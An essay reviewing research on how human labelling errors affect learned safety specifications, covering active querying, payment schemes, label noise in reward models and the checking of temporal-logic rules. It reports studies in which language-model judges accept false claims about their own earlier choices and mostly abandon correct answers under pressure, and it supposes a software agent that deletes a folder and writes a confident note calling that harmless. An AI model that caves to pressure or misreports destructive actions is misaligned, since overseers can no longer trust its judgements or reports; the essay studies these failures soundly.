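Much of the work on asking people fewer questions ignores human error. *Careful Judge* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, October 2026) describes a system called CARE that decides which cases a person needs to see. An AI model makes a yes-or-no judgement and states its confidence. CARE then adjusts both, using the pattern of past disagreements between the model and people. For example, if the model misjudged a pedestrian at one junction, CARE relies on it less at similar junctions. CARE accepts the adjusted judgement if the confidence is above a threshold and otherwise asks a person, whose answer becomes the final decision and a new training example. It also asks about some cases only because the answers should be informative. On four datasets covering language, images, driving and robotics, CARE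 needed 25% to 81% fewer human answers than the methods it was compared with.

Zhang and colleagues assume that the person always gives the correct label, so they count any case sent to a person as having no risk. Suppose an engineer sets the tolerated error at 5% and CARE sends a fifth of cases to people, who get 15% of them wrong. That adds three percentage points of error that the guarantee doesn't cover. The real figure could well be higher, because CARE sends people the hard cases. And since CARE applies each answer to similar cases, one wrong label can affect decisions that no person sees.

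The assumption could be defended if the goal is simply to do what the person would have done, since their answer is then correct by definition, but this works only if the person has one answer. Someone who would say "safe" today and "unsafe" next week doesn't. A version of CARE that estimated how often people contradict themselves on each kind of case would need more human answers than the present one, but its guarantee would be more meaningful.

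### Replacing the labeller with a model

The cheapest way to save human time is to have a language model answer instead. A model can label 500 pairs without getting bored, and for some jobs it is plainly the better judge. Anthropic's classifier, for example, judged dangerous commands better than people, who approved most of the ones they were shown. This leaves open whether models avoid the weaknesses that make people unreliable.

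Wu tested fifteen models from eight providers for one such weakness, using a version of the swap that fooled his human participants. Each model compared two chatbot answers, chose one and explained why. Wu then calmly told it that it had preferred the other answer and asked what made that answer stronger. Nine of the models went along with the false claim in at most 1.5% of cases. The other six did so in 4.1% to 33% of cases.

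The models seem to have done far better than the people, who failed to object to 91% of swaps. But the models still had both answers and their own explanation in the conversation, while the people saw a single answer with no label. When Wu had the models give their choice without an explanation, four of the fifteen accepted significantly more false claims. DeepSeek-R1 went from accepting 1.5% of them to accepting 51.7%. Wu concludes that some models had been comparing the claim with their earlier text. Six models caught nearly every false claim with or without an explanation.

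In a different test, Wu reminded the models of their real choice but explicitly pressured them to change it. Models that had firmly corrected the mistake when someone calmly misstated their choice now mostly abandoned that choice. Across the thirteen models with usable data, the median rate of giving in was 91.4%.

This matters less in ordinary labelling, where the model judges each pair once and nobody argues with it. The danger is greater when the material under review includes arguments, for instance when a software agent deletes a folder and writes a confident note explaining why that was harmless.

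Wu's experiment also doesn't measure how well models judge safety. A model could detect every swap and still rate driving on the kerb as safe. He tested models from 2024 and 2025, including GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.3 and Claude Haiku 4.5, and newer ones may do better or worse.

Repeating a model's answers costs almost nothing, but the shared errors in the last column of the table limit the benefit sooner than they do with people's answers. A hundred runs of one model share all of its training, and models from different companies may have learned from much of the same text. So engineers still need some human answers to check the model against. Two hundred pairs would take one person 26 minutes. If the person and the model agreed on 90% of them, the true rate of agreement would probably lie between 85% and 93%. The disagreements are worth a second look from someone else, because the first person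 may be wrong.

### Paying people to look

Paying for human time only helps if people use that time to look at the clips. Rahtz and colleagues paid their contractors by the hour, which avoids rewarding them for rushing but doesn't reward them for paying attention. They describe the work as extremely monotonous and recommend having many people work short sessions rather than a few work long ones.

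Paying for correct answers seems the obvious alternative. Yin, Su and Li (2026), in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, show why it breaks down when an AI suggests each answer and the worker only has to check it. If the AI is wrong with probability $p$, and a worker who makes effort $e$ catches an error with probability $q(e)$, the final answer is right with probability

$$1 - p\,(1 - q(e)).$$

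If an AI is right 99% of the time, a worker who accepts all its outputs without reading them scores 99%, so careful work can add at most one percentage point.

Suppose an AI is right 99% of the time, and checking one of its suggestions costs a worker 3p in time and trouble, which is about seven seconds at £15 an hour. Checking changes the result only once in a hundred times, so the employer has to pay £3 for each correct answer to make checking worthwhile. If the AI improves to 99.9%, the payment rises to £30. Yin and colleagues prove that cleverer payment rules, including random spot checks, bonuses for high overall scores and pay for agreeing with other workers, don't solve this. The required payment may grow more slowly under such rules, but it still grows without limit as the AI gets better.

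Their solution is to plant errors, like the canaries that Mitchell and colleagues propose, and pay a bonus for correcting them. If one suggestion in twenty is a planted error, a bonus of 60p for each one corrected makes the 3p of effort worthwhile. The bonuses cost the employer an average of 3p per suggestion, however good the AI becomes. The planted errors can be altered suggestions or real AI mistakes that people corrected in the past. Real mistakes are harder to spot as plants because people can only recognise them by checking the suggestions.

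Yin and colleagues combine this with choosing which cases to ask workers about. Under their simplest assumptions, the best plan is to ask about each case with a probability proportional to the square root of the AI's expected squared error, so a case with four times the expected squared error is twice as likely to be chosen. They report that the combination saves 70% to 80% of the budget in two tests, one on a political survey and one on protein data. The tests used real data but no real workers. The researchers calculated the workers' behaviour from their model, which assumes that all workers are rational, alike and aware of how often errors are planted.

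They do recognise that active learning usually assumes reliable answers, which makes their approach more realistic than CARE's on this point. But in their model, workers make mistakes only through lack of effort. That fits a worker who clicks through obvious errors, but not the people in the kidney studies, who took longer over the answers that departed from their usual choice. A bonus won't help when the judgement itself is difficult, such as deciding whether 10 cm from the kerb is too close.

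The bonus could also encourage workers to reverse every suggestion. On a yes-or-no question such as "is this clip safe?", that would correct all the planted errors and earn every bonus. The model leaves this out because its workers never change a correct answer. To discourage blanket reversals, an employer would also have to plant some correct suggestions and deduct money from anyone who reversed them.

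## How human errors reach the learned safety specification

A well-designed bonus can get people to look at every clip, but some of their answers will still be wrong. The last of the seven premises is that these errors don't seriously harm what the system learns. Whether that is true depends more on which answers are wrong than on how many.

### Spoiling answers on purpose

Kazantzidis and colleagues deliberately changed some of the answers in their car-racing study and trained new cars on the altered answers. They first changed 60% of the answers to non-critical queries, where the car stays on the road in both clips. The cars trained on plain preferences did much worse. The car trained with safety questions covered somewhat less track but still spent almost no time on the grass.

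They then changed answers to critical queries, and this time every method failed. The car trained with safety questions still did fairly well on the grass measure when up to 10% of these answers were wrong, but not when more than 15% were.

The two percentages are of different totals. About three quarters of the answered pairs in the study contained an unsafe clip. If that was also true of the 500 answers used for training, 60% of the non-critical ones is about 75 answers and 15% of the critical ones is about 56. So a roughly similar number of wrong answers left the car safe when the errors were non-critical and made it unsafe when they were critical.

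The labels explain much of this. When both clips are safe, the label stays between 0.25 and 0.75, so a wrong answer can move it by at most half the scale. Mistaking a safe clip for an unsafe one, or the reverse, moves the label from 1 to 0. Plain preferences use the whole scale for every comparison, so a mistake about speed moves the label as far as a mistake about grass.

A simple calculation shows how errors weaken what the reward model learns. Suppose people judge many near-identical pairs in which one car is on the road and the other is on the grass. If every answer is right, training keeps increasing the difference in reward between the two. The best fit is a difference of 2.9 if 5% of the answers are reversed and 1.7 if 15% are, which is still more than the 1.1 for an ordinary preference. The calculation therefore predicts a gradual decline rather than a collapse soon after 15%. But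 the reward model learns from only a few hundred varied examples, and a few dozen wrong ones may change which features it links to danger.

The two labellers in the study disagreed on 2% of critical queries, which is below the 10% to 15% limit. The figure rises to 12%, within that range, if queries that only one of them skipped count as disagreements. The comparison is rough because the planted errors were random, whereas the second labeller consistently leaned towards "safe" near the kerb. A more lenient labeller might have moved the car closer to the edge than this one did.

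### An accuracy score that barely moves

Wu did a similar experiment with chatbot replies. He took 160,800 pairs in which people had marked the better reply, randomly swapped some of the labels, and trained reward models of two sizes (86 million and 2 billion parameters). He then tested them on 8,552 other pairs with their original labels.

The usual test of a reward model is how often it gives the preferred reply the higher score. For the smaller model, this accuracy fell by only 0.9 percentage points when 10% of the labels were swapped, and by 4.5 points when 30% were. Wu also measured the margin, or how much higher the preferred reply scored on average. The smaller model's margin halved when 16% of the labels were swapped, and the larger model's halved at 33%.

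Accuracy can hide a lot of change. With 10% of labels swapped, the smaller model reversed its choice on 11% of the test pairs. Some of these reversals turned right answers into wrong ones and others did the opposite, so they nearly cancelled out. (Retraining may cause some reversals even with the same labels.)

The halved margin does harm only if the order of the replies changes as well. Random swaps bring every probability closer to 50%, so margins should shrink even if the model still ranks every pair correctly. For example, if 95% of people prefer one reply, the reward difference is 2.9. If 16% of the labels are then swapped, only about 81% of them favour that reply and the difference falls to 1.4, which is about half.

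Wu tested this by having a language model write 64 replies to each of 200 prompts. Each reward model picked its highest-scoring reply, and Wu scored the picks with the reward model trained on unswapped labels. The more labels were swapped, the smaller the improvement over a random pick. At 50% the improvement disappeared, because the labels were then random. But the scores that each model gave its own picks kept rising as it had more replies to choose from, even for the model trained on random labels, so engineers who watched only those scores would not have noticed the problem.

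The smaller model trained on coin tosses also tended to give longer replies higher scores (a rank correlation of 0.39). So a specification learned from bad labels can depend systematically on an easily measured feature that nobody asked for, such as length.

Large labelling errors have gone unnoticed in practice. Wu describes a scoring bug in UltraFeedback, a widely used collection of rated chatbot replies. People found the bug only by inspecting the data by hand, months after the dataset's release. Correcting it changed the preferred reply in nearly half of the examples.

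Wu infers that 10% to 15% of the labels in his own dataset were already wrong, because researchers had agreed with the labellers about 63% of the time. The true figure may be higher. If researchers and labellers made independent mistakes at the same rate, 63% agreement would mean that each was wrong about 24% of the time.

### Close calls and clear ones

Wu also compared two ways of swapping 30% of the labels. Swapping labels on the pairs with the smallest margins, the close calls, nearly destroyed the signal in both models, while swapping those with the largest margins left it largely intact. The smaller model reversed its choice on 40% of test pairs after the close-call swaps and on 23% after the others. If this holds generally, human inconsistency would be especially harmful, because people change their answers most often on close calls.

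The result is surprising, though. If people split evenly on a pair, swapping its label only replaces one arbitrary choice with another, while swapping the label on a pair that 95% of people agree on teaches the model the opposite of the truth. Wu's explanation is that a reward model learns disproportionately from close calls. That is plausible for correct labels, since a clear pair with the right label hardly changes the rewards. But a clear pair with the wrong label changes them more than any close call does. Perhaps the pairs that the model scored as close weren't close for people. The comparison used one dataset and one error rate, so it needs repeating before engineers plan their labelling around it.

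It also seems to conflict with the car study, where the most harmful errors were on critical queries, most of which were easy to judge. Together, the two studies don't support a general rule about whether errors on close calls or on clear cases matter more.

 

What matters is which answers teach the thing engineers care about, and how much weight training gives them.

### Keeping only the answers people agree on

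One response to doubtful answers is to throw them away. Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues (2024), in *Can You Rely on Synthetic Labellers in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning?*, tested this on a simulated two-legged figure that had to learn to stand, walk or run. Fifty people judged each pair of clips, and the majority answer became the label. From the first 200 pairs, the researchers trained on the 100 with the highest agreement, the 100 with the lowest, or 100 chosen at random. In these results, 1 means that the figure did as well as one trained on the task's true reward:

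| Pairs used for training | Standing | Walking | Running |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 chosen at random | 0.66 | 0.87 | 1.01 |
| 100 with the most agreement | 0.55 | 0.56 | 1.08 |
| 100 with the least agreement | 0.44 | 0.49 | 0.87 |

Choosing the pairs with the highest agreement gave worse results than choosing at random for two tasks, and the difference for running was within normal variation. The test covered only one round of feedback and a short training period. The high and low groups also shared 27 pairs, because people could not judge 27 of the 200 pairs, which left only 173.

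This is compatible with Wu's finding that errors on close calls do great damage, because a reversed label teaches the model the opposite of what people think, whereas the model learns nothing from a discarded pair. Discarding close calls still loses useful information if most of their labels are correct.

Metcalf and colleagues' labels were probably better than the low agreement suggests. If 60% of people prefer one clip, a single labeller will pick the other clip 40% of the time, but a majority of 50 people will pick the preferred clip about 90% of the time. Few engineers can collect 50 answers per pair, but collecting a few more on disputed clips may still be better than deleting those clips. In the car study, deleting them would remove many of the clips near the kerb, which show where "unsafe" begins.

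Higher agreement also didn't guarantee good results. Over ten rounds of feedback, agreement rose from a kappa of about 0.1 to 0.45. Yet after the last round, the figures trained on people's answers did worse than those trained on answers from a program that always followed the true reward (0.61 against 0.96 for standing). Metcalf and colleagues think people found it harder to guide the figure once its behaviour was close to the goal. When people tried to teach it to walk, it learned to run instead, with both feet off the ground at once.

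### A learner has to assume how people err

Engineers have to assume something about when people make mistakes in order to turn their answers into rewards. With the Bradley–Terry formula, they assume that people make many mistakes when two clips are nearly equal and few when one is much better. If people err in some other way, their mistakes end up in the rewards.

Suppose a labeller strongly objects to touching the kerb, but notices a brief touch in a small video only 20% of the time and otherwise guesses. The labeller will choose the clean clip in 60% of pairs, which the formula turns into a reward difference of only 0.4. If driving faster adds 1.1 to the reward, a fast clip with a kerb touch will outscore a slow, clean one. The labeller's missed touches have then taught the system to accept kerb contact in exchange for speed, a trade the labeller never made.

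If engineers knew how often people overlook the kerb, they could correct for it. Wu points out that existing methods for correcting noisy labels all assume that the pattern of errors can be identified. One might hope to identify it by collecting enough behaviour, but Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argue that behaviour alone can never be enough. Their argument goes like this:

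1. What people do depends on what they want and on how they turn their wants into actions. The paper calls the second part a planner, and it includes all their biases and mistakes.
2. An observer sees only the resulting behaviour. Any set of wants fits that behaviour if we combine it with a suitable planner, even if the observer knows what the person would do in every possible situation.
3. A machine can't protect itself by choosing a cautious action. Whatever it does, some set of wants that fits the behaviour would make its loss at least half as large as the worst possible loss.
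4. Preferring the simplest explanation doesn't help, because some absurd explanations are about as simple as any can be. One is that the person wants nothing and just happens to act this way. Another is that they want to do exactly what they do, and never make a mistake.
5. If we take the correct explanation and reverse both the wants and the planner, the result fits the behaviour equally well and is almost as simple.
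6. A reasonable explanation is more complicated than the absurd ones, because it has to describe each bias and how strongly it affects people.

Suppose a labeller chooses the car on the road over the car on the grass in 90% of pairs. We would say that the labeller wants the car on the road and errs 10% of the time. But the same answers would also fit a labeller who wants the car on the grass and errs 90% of the time, and more answers of the same kind cannot show which explanation is true.

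The second step is easy to prove, since a planner can ignore what the person wants. The fourth and fifth depend on how we measure simplicity. Armstrong and Mindermann measure it by the length of the shortest computer program that describes an explanation, and they admit that someone could invent a programming language in which the correct explanation is the shortest. So they claim the result only for "reasonable" languages, a term that nobody has defined satisfactorily.

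The sixth step is a conjecture, which the paper supports with evidence that biases are intricate. For example, an irrelevant number can change what people will pay for something, and the effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree, between and within cultures, about what counts as rational. The paper adds that thousands of years of thinking about rationality haven't produced a simple theory, which is weaker evidence. But the fifth step doesn't depend on the sixth, and it already shows that simplicity can't distinguish a preference from its opposite.

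An obvious objection is that people work out what others want all the time, and often agree about it. Armstrong and Mindermann reply that people must share assumptions that they didn't get from observation alone, which they call normative assumptions. Engineers can build such assumptions into a system, so the result is less bleak than it first appears. Assuming that labellers usually mean "unsafe" when they say it is enough to rule out the reversed explanation, and hardly anyone would object. (It is still an assumption, because saying "unsafe" is a piece of behaviour too.)

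The argument matters more for disputes like the one about the kerb. Engineers can count a labeller's mistakes about whether a wheel crossed the line, because that is a matter of fact. But if a labeller says 10 cm is not too close, that could be a mistake or a real tolerance for risk, and labelling more clips won't show which. Engineers might choose to trust the answer a labeller gives after a replay and a rest. That seems sensible, but they have to assume it, because the data can't confirm it.

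### Dangers that no clip shows

People can only judge the dangers they see. Suppose a danger appears in a share $p$ of clips, and someone looks at $n$ independent clips without finding it. The probability of this is $(1-p)^n$. Setting it to 5% gives

$$p \approx \frac{3}{n},$$

the upper limit on how common the danger could be, at 95% confidence. After 1,000 clean clips, it could still be in 0.3% of them. To bring the limit down to one in 10,000, someone has to look at 30,000 clips. In the car study, a pair of clips took 7.88 seconds to judge, so this would take about 33 hours.

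Each clip in the study shows about 0.6 seconds of driving, so a danger in one clip out of 10,000 would come up about every 100 minutes of driving. Ruling out a danger that comes up once in 1,000 hours would take 18 million clips, or roughly ten years of full-time work.

These figures also assume that the reviewer misses nothing. If the reviewer missed 30% of such rare dangers, as people did with the rarest targets in the X-ray experiment, the 33 hours would become 47.

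The clips in the car study were also not independent. The 1,000 clips in the 500 pairs came from ten drives, so short that the average moment must have appeared in two clips. If we count each drive as one observation, a danger that never appeared could still occur in 26% of drives. Even that figure assumes ordinary driving, but the person at the controls chose where to go.

Staging a dangerous event is much easier than waiting for one to happen. Kazantzidis and colleagues recommend that the original recordings include past failures or controlled accidents, such as a vehicle stopping gently against foam barriers or a robot dropping plastic cups instead of porcelain ones. Where a real accident would be catastrophic, as at the edge of a cliff, engineers can count being near the danger as unsafe.

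This works only for dangers that someone has thought of. If the recordings contain no wet roads, the learned simulator can't learn how a car skids, so neither a person driving in it nor a program searching it is likely to find that danger. The trained car did cope with some changes that weren't in the recordings, such as driving the track in the opposite direction, but these altered the road's layout without adding a new kind of danger. On a narrower road, the car trained with safety questions still tried to stay off the grass even when it barely fitted.

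### Dangers that the display hides

A learned simulator can also leave a danger off the screen. If it blurs out a pothole, the labeller will judge the picture correctly but label a dangerous road as safe. Labellers can skip a visibly garbled clip, but they have no reason to skip one that looks normal. Adding more labellers won't help, because they all see the same picture.

How much the simulator's accuracy matters depends on the danger. Kazantzidis and colleagues repeated the study with simulators trained on fewer recordings. A simulator trained on 25 recordings instead of 600 could barely reproduce a bend, yet the car trained with safety questions drove almost as well as before. With ten recordings, the car could hardly drive. Grass is large and green, so even a poor simulator can show it. The version with potholes and other cars generally needed more recordings.

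Engineers could check whether a simulator leaves out dangers by replaying the actions from a real recording in it and asking people to judge both versions. If people see a danger only in the recording, the simulator leaves it out. This check wouldn't reveal dangers that no camera shows, such as worn brakes.

### Checking the rule instead of the clips

Since clips can't cover everything, another option is to write the specification as a rule and have people check the rule. Engineers often write such rules in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about time. As *Interpretable Safety Validation for Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) explains, a formula can express that a quantity always stays below 10 between two moments, or that it reaches 13 at some point. The paper argues that such formulas suit interpretable models partly because they are easy to put into ordinary language.

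In *STL*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) found 25 papers that claimed temporal logic was interpretable, none of which had tested the claim on anyone but their own authors. They therefore ran an experiment with 62 people, 13 of whom said they were familiar with formal methods. Participants saw a starting position in a simple game of capture the flag and a rule for the blue team, and had to say whether every plan that obeyed the rule would win. If not, they had to say whether no plan could obey the rule or some plans that obeyed it would lose.

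For example, a rule might require the blue player to reach the flag within 20 steps and never enter a red player's square. A plan that does this and brings the flag home wins. But the rule isn't valid, because it also allows the player to take the flag and stay there.

People were right 45% of the time on average. Guessing randomly among the three possible answers would have averaged 33%, and always answering "valid" would have averaged 50%, because half of the rules were valid.

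People also tended to make the dangerous mistake of accepting rules that allowed the blue team to lose. They were right more often than wrong about valid rules, but the reverse was true for these. Siu and colleagues suspect that people looked for one winning plan and stopped when they found it, whereas checking a rule requires looking for a losing one.

Translating the symbols into English or drawing the rule as a decision tree made no significant difference, though people liked the English version best. People who knew more about formal methods scored somewhat higher (a correlation of 0.28). But the group familiar with formal methods was highly confident, and no less confident when wrong, so asking experts how sure they are wouldn't identify their mistakes.

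The task was new to everyone, most participants had no training in formal methods, and a wrong answer cost them only a small bonus. Practised reviewers might do much better. Siu and colleagues also reanalysed an earlier study in which students and researchers who knew temporal logic judged whether a sequence of events obeyed a formula. Those participants did better on this easier task, but in one of the three rounds they weren't significantly more often right than wrong about sequences that broke the formula.

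Siu and colleagues suggest asking people to pick the valid rule from several, showing examples of what a rule allows, and training people to look for violations, as auditors do. They didn't test these ideas. Examples could help a lot if a computer searched for the worst behaviour that a rule allows. It could do this in capture the flag, where losing has a precise definition, but unsafe driving has no such definition.

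Language models can now help translate requirements into temporal logic. But they make mistakes, and *A Tree-Shaped Tableau for Checking the Satisfiability of Signal Temporal Logic* (2025) says the translation needs accurate human supervision. The capture-the-flag results suggest that such supervision will be hard to provide.

### Asking again when the model disagrees

Engineers can also look for wrong answers after people have given them. Kazantzidis and colleagues propose training several reward models on a set of answers known to be correct. The models then predict the answer to each new query. If the person's answer is far from the average prediction, or the predictions vary too much, the program flags the answer for the person to check.

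Suppose the models give the first clip a 97% chance of being better because the second car is on the grass. If the labeller says that only the first clip is safe, the label is 1 and the program accepts it. If the labeller overlooks the grass, calls both clips safe and prefers the first, the label is 0.75 and the program repeats the query. The repeat can catch an error that engineers would miss if they rechecked only the queries recorded as critical, because overlooking a danger makes a critical query look non-critical.

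The researchers tested the method only after labelling had finished, by planting errors among correct answers. It easily detected obvious slips. They had to set the permitted gap between 0.01 and 0.1 to detect debatable answers as well without constant interruptions. No labeller has used the system yet, so nobody knows how people would respond to the prompts.

How labellers respond when a model disagrees with them could decide whether rechecking those choices reduces errors. Suppose a labeller and a model each get 10% of 1,000 two-way choices wrong, independently of each other. They will disagree on 180, and the labeller will be right on 90 of those. If the labeller judges the 180 afresh with the same error rate, the labeller's total errors fall from 100 to 28. If the labeller adopts the model's answer each time, the labeller corrects 90 errors but introduces 90 new ones, so the total stays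 at 100.

A prompt that says "the model disagrees" encourages people to change their answers to match the model's. It would be better to show the clips again later, without the model's prediction and mixed with clips on which nobody disagreed. Even then, the method can't find mistakes that the labeller and the model share. If the initial answers assumed to be correct treated the kerb as road, the program would accept every later answer that made the same mistake and flag the ones that didn't.

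### Giving reliable people more weight

When several people answer each question, engineers can give the more reliable ones more influence. Huang, Zong and colleagues do this for chatbots in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (ICML 2026). Their method estimates each labeller's reliability, infers the most likely true label, and focuses training on pairs with strong agreement. They report better results than with widely used training methods.

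Such weighting can help because it gives more accurate labellers more influence. In the textbook case, where people make independent mistakes on a two-way choice, the best weight for someone who is right with probability $a$ is $\ln\frac{a}{1-a}$. A labeller who is right 90% of the time gets a weight of 2.2, and one who is right 60% of the time gets 0.4. The more accurate labeller therefore outvotes five of the less accurate ones, who would win a simple majority vote.

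Giving more weight to pairs with strong agreement is harder to justify for safety. It resembles the selection that did not improve Metcalf and colleagues' simulated figure, although giving a pair less weight is milder than discarding it, and chatbot replies are a different task. In driving, it would again reduce the influence of clips near the kerb.

The bigger difficulty is finding out who is reliable. Methods without correct answers to check against usually have to judge labellers by how well they agree with each other. Suppose seven labellers out of ten misread the instructions and think the kerb is road. The three who read them correctly will look unreliable, so the method will give them less weight, perhaps even on clips that have nothing to do with the kerb. The shared mistake will then have even more influence than it would in a simple majority vote.

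Clips with known answers would avoid this. The original racing game's software can record whether a wheel touched the grass, so engineers could mix some of those recordings into the work and score each labeller on them. They should keep separate scores for separate dangers, since someone who never misses a crash may still overlook the kerb. There is no correct answer to how close to the kerb is too close, so disagreeing with the majority about this is no reason to give a labeller less weight.
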